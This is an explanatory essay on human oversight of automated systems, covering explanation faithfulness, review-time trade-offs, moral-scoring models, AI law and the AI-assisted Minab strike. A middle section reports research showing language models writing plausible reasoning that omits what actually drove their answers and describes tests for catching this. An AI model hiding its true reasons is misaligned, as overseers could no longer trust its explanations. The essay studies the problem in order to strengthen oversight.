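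*AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites a more encouraging earlier study, in which causal explanations helped people notice when an AI was wrong. It also reports that people, unlike the car buyers, tend to question an AI when its visual and written explanations contradict each other. Such results may differ because people can check some explanations but not others. Some research suggests that whether people can check an explanation predicts how they rely on an AI better than whether they are given one. People can use the photograph to check a claim that a car has a dented door, but not a claim that the model gave mileage a weight of 0.3.

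In Verhagen's 2025 experiment, 72 people supervised a firefighting robot that rated the moral sensitivity of each decision from 0 to 6. The robot made the less sensitive decisions itself and left the others to the person, who could take any decision back from the robot. One group received no additional explanation. Another saw a chart of how much each factor, such as the temperature, had added to the rating. A third saw the possible good and bad consequences of each option, such as rescuing a victim or losing a firefighter.

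People who saw the consequences took back more decisions than either of the other groups. They did so especially often for highly sensitive decisions when working with the version of the robot that kept more decisions for itself. The chart made no measurable difference. An explanation can therefore make people intervene more if it tells them what is at stake rather than how the machine reached its score.

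The association between explanation and behaviour was small, at 0.086 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). Despite the extra interventions, the groups did not differ in how many victims they rescued. Verhagen had written the consequences by hand before the experiment. A real robot would have to predict them in an unfamiliar building, and a wrong prediction could lead people to intervene in the wrong cases.

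A team may want explanations even if they don't improve its results. *Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (2025) found that people rated collaboration with a software agent more highly when it shared its inferences about their goals, although the team performed no better. People who enjoy working with a machine might keep using it for longer, whether or not it helps them.

### Explanations that are convincing but untrue

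An explanation is faithful if it describes the process that produced the action. RescueBot followed fixed rules, so its designers could attach the true reason to each message. A language model may instead write a plausible explanation that doesn't describe how it reached its decision. For example, a model might reject a loan because of the applicant's postcode but write that their income is too low. A bank official who checks the income and finds it modest may then believe the explanation.

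Many current models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers can test whether this reasoning is faithful by adding a hint to the question, such as a note that the answer is C. If the model then switches to C but its reasoning never mentions the hint, the reasoning has left out what drove the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites tests that Yanda Chen and colleagues published in 2025, in which reasoning models that relied on a hint mentioned it less than 20 percent of the time.

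Given that figure, a factor's absence from a model's written reasoning is only weak evidence that it didn't affect the decision. Suppose investigators think there is a 50 percent chance that a faulty sensor reading drove a model's decision. Suppose the reading would appear in the written reasoning in 20 percent of the cases where it drove the decision, and never otherwise. If it doesn't appear, the probability falls only to 44 percent. Newer models may disclose such factors more often, but investigators would have to measure this for the model in question.

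Another test, used in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, is to insert an error into the model's reasoning and let the model continue. If a mistake in one line of a calculation carries through to the answer, the model was using that line. If the answer stays the same, the model may have ignored the line or corrected the mistake without mentioning it.

These tests do not show that written reasoning is always unfaithful. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports earlier findings that this reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to solve the problem. A model may need many written steps for a long calculation, but it can use a hint without writing anything. The paper also cites evidence that reasoning can be "performative", where a model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer. A long explanation is therefore not evidence of a careful decision.

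Models that write out their reasoning are more faithful than those that don't, according to the research reviewed in *Lie to Me* (2026). But reasoning can seem faithful and still be hard to monitor if it omits an important factor, and this varies greatly between model families. For example, a drone might truthfully report that it turned back because its battery was low, but leave out that it had also lost its map. An operator who replaced the battery and sent the drone out again would soon lose it.

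*Position* (2026) describes a test that would suit an accident investigation. The researcher changes the factor given as decisive in the model's explanation and checks whether the decision changes as the explanation implies. In the loan example, the bank would raise the income listed on the application and resubmit it. If the model still rejects the application, income wasn't the deciding factor. The paper also proposes using such tests in training to reward models whose explanations match their behaviour. This would help most if the tests covered many kinds of factor, because a model could otherwise learn to give faithful explanations only for the factors its trainers checked.

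### What to tell a pilot in three seconds

None of these experiments tested explanations during an emergency takeover. They do suggest what a takeover message should contain, namely something true that the person can check. Suppose a light aircraft detects a loss of cabin pressure and begins to descend by itself. It could display either of these messages:

| Message | Words | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
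| "Cabin pressure reads low. Descending to 10,000 feet. Red button cancels." | 11 | About 3 seconds |
| "Please stay calm. Your flight assistant has everything under control." | 10 | About 2.5 seconds |

The first message gives the trigger, the manoeuvre and the way to stop it. The word "reads" keeps the message true even if the sensor is faulty. A pilot who looks at a separate gauge and sees normal pressure can work out that the sensor has failed and cancel the descent. If the gauge also shows low pressure, the pilot knows to put on an oxygen mask. The figure of 10,000 feet also lets the pilot check whether any mountains ahead are higher than that.

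The second message would be the same in every takeover, whether the cause was lost pressure, a fire or a software error. Its entropy is therefore 0, and it gives the pilot no information about this emergency. It may also be false, since an aircraft with a broken sensor does not have everything under control. Passengers might still prefer it on a questionnaire.

To keep the first message faithful, designers should generate it from the same reading that triggers the descent. A language model given only the descent could generate a likely but wrong reason, such as the weather. The message should also report what the machine measured instead of what it infers about the people aboard. Near Aspen, Autoland wrongly reported that the pilot was incapacitated, but a message that the cabin had lost pressure would have been true.

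A short message leaves out details that the aircraft can store, including the readings of every pressure sensor, the time of each decision and the alternatives that the software rejected. The pilot doesn't need these details during the descent, but an investigator would need them to find out whether the sensor failed, whether the software ignored a second sensor, and whether the pilot had enough time to cancel.

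## Preventing unethical outcomes without losing efficiency

Checking a machine's decisions takes human time, and saving that time is often the reason for using the machine. To prevent harm without giving up this benefit, designers have to use as little human time as possible while keeping the expected harm below a limit.

Suppose a benefits office's software makes 1,000 decisions a day, of which 20 would do serious harm, such as cutting off the income of someone who is entitled to it. An official has 400 minutes a day to review them. If the official spends t minutes reviewing a harmful decision, the chance of noticing the harm is 1 − exp(−t/2). The first minute gives a 39 percent chance, while the fifth adds only about 5 percentage points.

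| What the official reviews | Time per case | Harmful decisions included | Chance of noticing each | Harmful decisions caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 cases | 24 seconds | 20 | 18% | 3.6 |
| 200 cases chosen at random | 2 minutes | 4 | 63% | 2.5 |
| 200 cases that software flags as risky | 2 minutes | 16 | 63% | 10.1 |

Fewer interactions can therefore prevent more harm, but only if enough of the harmful cases are flagged. The 200 flagged cases must include at least six of the 20 harmful ones for this approach to prevent more harm than a quick look at every case.

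Whether reviewing the flagged cases is enough also depends on how many harmful decisions the office accepts. If it accepts ten a day, reviewing the flagged cases takes 392 minutes, compared with 1,386 for reviewing all cases equally. But if it accepts only three, no amount of time on the flagged cases is enough, because four harmful decisions never reach the official.

An official who sees only flagged cases also can't tell whether the flagging has got worse. Checking 20 of the 800 unflagged cases each day would help, but even perfect checks would find a harmful decision only about once every ten days.

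### What the calculation assumes

The calculation gives every harmful decision the same weight. Suppose instead that one of the 20 would cause a death, which the office scores as 100, while the others score 1 each. If the software flags the deadly decision, reviewing the flagged cases prevents about 73 points of expected harm. If it doesn't, the same review prevents only 10 points, while a quick look at every case prevents about 22. The office also has to defend the score of 100, which it cannot derive from measurement. Even if the office meets a limit on total harm, all the remaining harm could fall on one group, such as applicants who speak little of the local language, unless it sets a separate limit for each group.

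The formula also assumes that the official is as alert on the 200th case as on the first. In Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands, testers who had handled 50 or more requests refused less than a third as often as those early in a session. If the official's chance of noticing harm fell in the same proportion after 50 cases, reviewing the flagged cases would catch 4.8 harmful decisions instead of 10.1, and reviewing everything would catch 1.2 instead of 3.6. Fatigue strengthens the case for reviewing fewer decisions, but it makes both results much worse. Baum and Laux add that supervising a machine requires vigilance without the engagement of doing the work, citing Bainbridge's 1983 finding that automation often leaves people with a harder task and less practice at it.

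A measure can also become unreliable once people have a reason to score well on it. Suppose the office judges the flagging software by the share of flagged cases that prove harmful, which is 8 percent in the example. The designers could raise this to 100 percent by having the software flag only the five most blatant cases, but 15 harmful decisions would then go through. If managers count interventions, officials can raise their count by changing harmless details. Reducing the total of discovered harm is even easier, since the office can stop looking for it. Planted faults and random audits are harder to manipulate, as long as the people under review don't choose the cases.

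The example also assumes that the official never causes harm. Suppose instead that the official wrongly overturns 1 percent of the sound decisions they review, and that each error is as harmful as one of the original 20 harmful decisions. Reviewing everything would then prevent 3.6 harmful decisions and cause 9.8, while reviewing only the flagged cases would prevent 10.1 and cause 1.8. Baum and Laux cite work by Green and Chen showing that an algorithm's risk scores can make people's decisions worse and less fair.

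People can also do great harm without a machine's help, as the Germanwings copilot did. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, writes about his Ranger platoon's 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan in 2009, but still argues for human judgement over autonomous weapons. Because people aren't reliably right, that argument needs another basis, such as their ability to recognise situations nobody planned for, or the view that a person should answer for a killing.

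Lyons and colleagues warn against calling an AI "ethical", because the word suggests that designers can train a machine to guarantee ethical behaviour. They prefer to hold the people and the machine to a standard together, and to use run-time assurance to enforce specific limits. Run-time assurance works best for limits that engineers can state precisely. A monitor can keep an aircraft above 5,000 feet, but "equitable", one of the US Defense Department's five principles for AI, is much harder to turn into a command.

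### A formula for moral judgement

Veljko Dubljević of North Carolina State University and his colleagues are trying to make moral judgement computable. In their Agent, Deed and Consequence model, people judge an action by considering the agent's character and intentions, the deed itself, and its consequences. North Carolina State University's *Mathematical Formula Tackles Complex Moral Decision-Making in AI* reports that the team has turned the model into a formula and decision trees for machines such as carebots, robots that help look after patients. Dubljević says earlier attempts focused on consequences alone.

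A simple scoring system, invented here for illustration, can combine the three factors by giving each one +1 if it is good and −1 if it is bad. Suppose a nurse lies to a demanding patient in order to treat a more urgent one first. The intention and the consequence are good but the lie is bad, so the total is +1. If the nurse tells the same lie to take a longer break and a patient suffers, all three factors are bad and the total is −3.

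Dubljević's own example is harder. A carebot must choose between an unconscious patient who needs urgent care and a less urgent patient who demands to go first. Helping the unconscious patient has a good aim and probably a good result, but the patient can't consent. If the designers score treatment without consent as −1, the total is +1 and the carebot helps. If they give the deed triple weight, the total is −1 and it doesn't. A survey could show which weight most people prefer, but it couldn't establish whether that weight is morally right.

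Joseph Lyons, a co-author of the carebot paper, and his Air Force colleagues also explain why models of human judgement may not suit machines. People judge one another partly by intention, but it is unclear whether they see good intentions in a machine's behaviour or only programming. They also hold machines to different standards. In research that Lyons and colleagues cite, people judged robotic nurses more negatively than human nurses for medicating a patient by force, and blamed a robot more harshly than a human for choosing to save two boaters who had caused an accident over an innocent victim. Scores based on how people judge human nurses might therefore not predict what they would accept from a carebot.

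Dubljević and his co-authors accept that machines can't yet compute the moral theories behind ethical principles. A more modest use of the model would be to decide when to ask a person. The carebot could act when all three factors are favourable, refuse when all are unfavourable, and refer mixed cases to a nurse. It would still need a default for emergencies, because the unconscious patient may die before a nurse responds.

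### What the rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems while they are in use. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and this requirement was originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing it to as late as December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

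Baum and Laux define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared and able to intervene to reduce the risks from AI "substantially". They don't set a threshold for "substantially", because there is no agreement on what is "safe enough" and because the effect of oversight depends on the technology, the person and the setting.

A U.S. Department of Defense directive requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department kept this wording when it revised the directive in 2023. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, calls the phrase a centrepiece of the US position at the United Nations, while Human Rights Watch (2023) criticises the department for leaving it ambiguous.

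The directive remains in force, and Congress may add detail. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished drafting in June 2026. The draft would write the phrase into law and require ways to supervise and stop a weapon, records of how it selected targets, and a database of failures and near misses. It would also ban using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The committee wants a Pentagon testing office to check that the systems work in realistic conditions, although the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds.

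The usual phrase at the United Nations is "meaningful human control". Baum and Laux mention a philosophical account by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven that sets two conditions for it. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons, and its actions must be traceable to a person who understands them. Under the first condition, a weapon would have to hold fire when civilians appear.

No treaty on autonomous weapons contains such a standard. The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. In *Autonomous weapons*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) urged them to act to preserve meaningful human control. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that they couldn't agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty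 mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to opposition from the United States and Russia.

None of these standards sets a numerical requirement, and an obvious one could make matters worse. If a law required people to review every decision, the benefits office would have to use the method that catches 3.6 harmful decisions instead of the one that catches 10.1. If the law also required two minutes per decision, the office would need 2,000 minutes a day. It would be better to require a result, such as reviewers catching at least 60 percent of planted harmful cases. But regulators would then have to decide how difficult the planted cases should be, and armies might not let outsiders run the test.

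### Being part of a decision or correcting it

Baum and Laux make a distinction that helps in comparing these rules. They call a person in the loop constitutive, because that person is a necessary part of each decision, and a person on the loop corrective.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". Many lawyers read it as requiring a person in the loop, but someone who signs every decision without reading it might satisfy that wording. Article 14 of the later AI Act instead requires effective oversight, which Baum and Laux regard as a corrective role. They therefore think a well-prepared person on the loop may protect people better than a compulsory signature.

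A person can correct a process while it runs, afterwards or in advance. Suppose flagged decisions in the benefits office wait for the official's signature, and the other 800 take effect immediately. The official is then constitutive for 200 decisions and has no role in the other 800. A colleague who audits the 800 a week later can improve future decisions but can't prevent harm that has already happened. The manager who sets the rules for flagging influences all 1,000 decisions without reading any, so a count of interactions would not include this influence. If a change to those rules reduced the number of harmful decisions among the flagged cases from 16 to 12, the official would catch 7.6 instead of 10.1.

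Baum and Laux also ask whether people form their judgement independently of the machine or through it. They describe an intensive-care doctor whose idea of a dangerous patient comes from long use of a warning system. The doctor can overrule the system but may share its blind spots. To counter this, they suggest adding an independent overseer at another level of the organisation, or showing the doctor where an independent benchmark gives a different result.

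### AI-assisted targeting in the Iran war

The 2026 US-Israeli war on Iran shows how important that independence is. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That is an average of one target every 86 seconds. The average doesn't show how long people spent on each target, because several teams can work at once and may have prepared targets in advance.

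On 28 February, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a UN mission that reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. According to other reports, the strike killed more than 120 children. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, explains that the basic error was that nobody had adequately updated the military's intelligence record after the site changed.

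The role of AI is less certain. EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school site as a target. Officials told Bloomberg that an internal Pentagon review blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a partisan newsletter, relays these findings, but its headline mentions only AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in September in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November.

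It is also unclear who made the final decision and what they checked. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believes a human made it, but this is his opinion, not an inquiry's finding. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reported in September that the US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility for the strike.

If Petraeus is right, the school was hit even though a person was part of the decision. More time might not have helped. In the formula for the benefits office, a longer look reveals more, but a reviewer who has only an outdated file learns as little in ten minutes as in one. That reviewer needs a recent image or a colleague who knows the area. One remedy would be to flag every target whose latest image is older than a set limit, which software could do by reading the image's date, without having to recognise a school.

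US Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World. These changes will help only if the new checks don't rely on the same old records.

Using AI to save time may have removed a check that would have worked. Erfan writes that the military relied on AI for work that used to take human analysts hours. Nobody has shown that the analysts would have noticed the school, but they would have had time to look for newer images. There is also no reason to assume from an earlier conflict that AI makes up for the lost time. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early use of military AI in Somalia reduced civilian harm. It reports that harm increased when the US introduced the technology, though this alone doesn't prove that AI was the cause.

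*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) argues that the danger grows when people become less engaged, not just because machines become more autonomous. It warns that software can narrow officers' options before any human review begins. It considers passive monitoring insufficient and proposes requiring human approval at set points as a conflict escalates, and keeping records that investigators can audit. It doesn't say where those points should be. At Minab, such a checkpoint would have helped only if it had required someone to look at newer evidence.

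### One leader who answers for the team

After such a strike, it can be unclear which of the analysts, officers, software makers and commanders is responsible. *Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams* (2022) proposes that each team have exactly one human leader who is responsible for everything it does. An inquiry must also be able to trace every action to an identifiable person or role in the organisation that uses or supplies the system.

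The proposal arranges the team like a military chain of command. Each member, human or machine, reports to one superior and has an "authorised power", the range of actions it may take without asking. It must refer any other decision to that superior. A delivery cart could have the power to wait or to cross a street at walking pace, but need permission to drive onto the pavement around a parked van. If the cart finds no safe action, it goes into a fail-safe mode and informs the others. Learning software may choose among the permitted actions but can't add new ones.

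These limits make the cart more predictable but don't rule out harm. Crossing at walking pace is permitted, but it is still dangerous if the software has failed to detect a pedestrian. The leader may also struggle to supervise a team in which software reassigns tasks and changes what appears on the screen. The proposal therefore requires the display to keep showing whatever the leader needs to accept responsibility.

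The law commissions of England and Scotland, which advise on legal reform, recommend a different rule for cars. They treat a vehicle as either autonomous or not. If it is autonomous, the organisations that supply and maintain the driving system are liable. Otherwise, the driver is liable. This division is harder to apply to a team that passes tasks back and forth many times an hour. A court would need a record of who held each task at the moment of the accident.

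Naming one leader establishes who must answer questions after an accident, but it doesn't establish who could have prevented it. A leader who nearly always follows a very accurate machine would have a Responsibility Quantification score close to zero and still be responsible for every result. At Minab, the leader might be the officer who approved the target, but an inquiry should also examine the roles of the people who left the record out of date and those who designed a process that didn't check how old the record was. It is therefore fairer to give one leader the duty to explain what happened and put it right than to place all the blame or legal liability on that person.

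A leader with that duty also needs the power to slow the team down. If the software in the benefits office referred 800 cases a day instead of 200, a leader with 400 minutes would have 30 seconds for each and would notice only 22 percent of the harmful ones.
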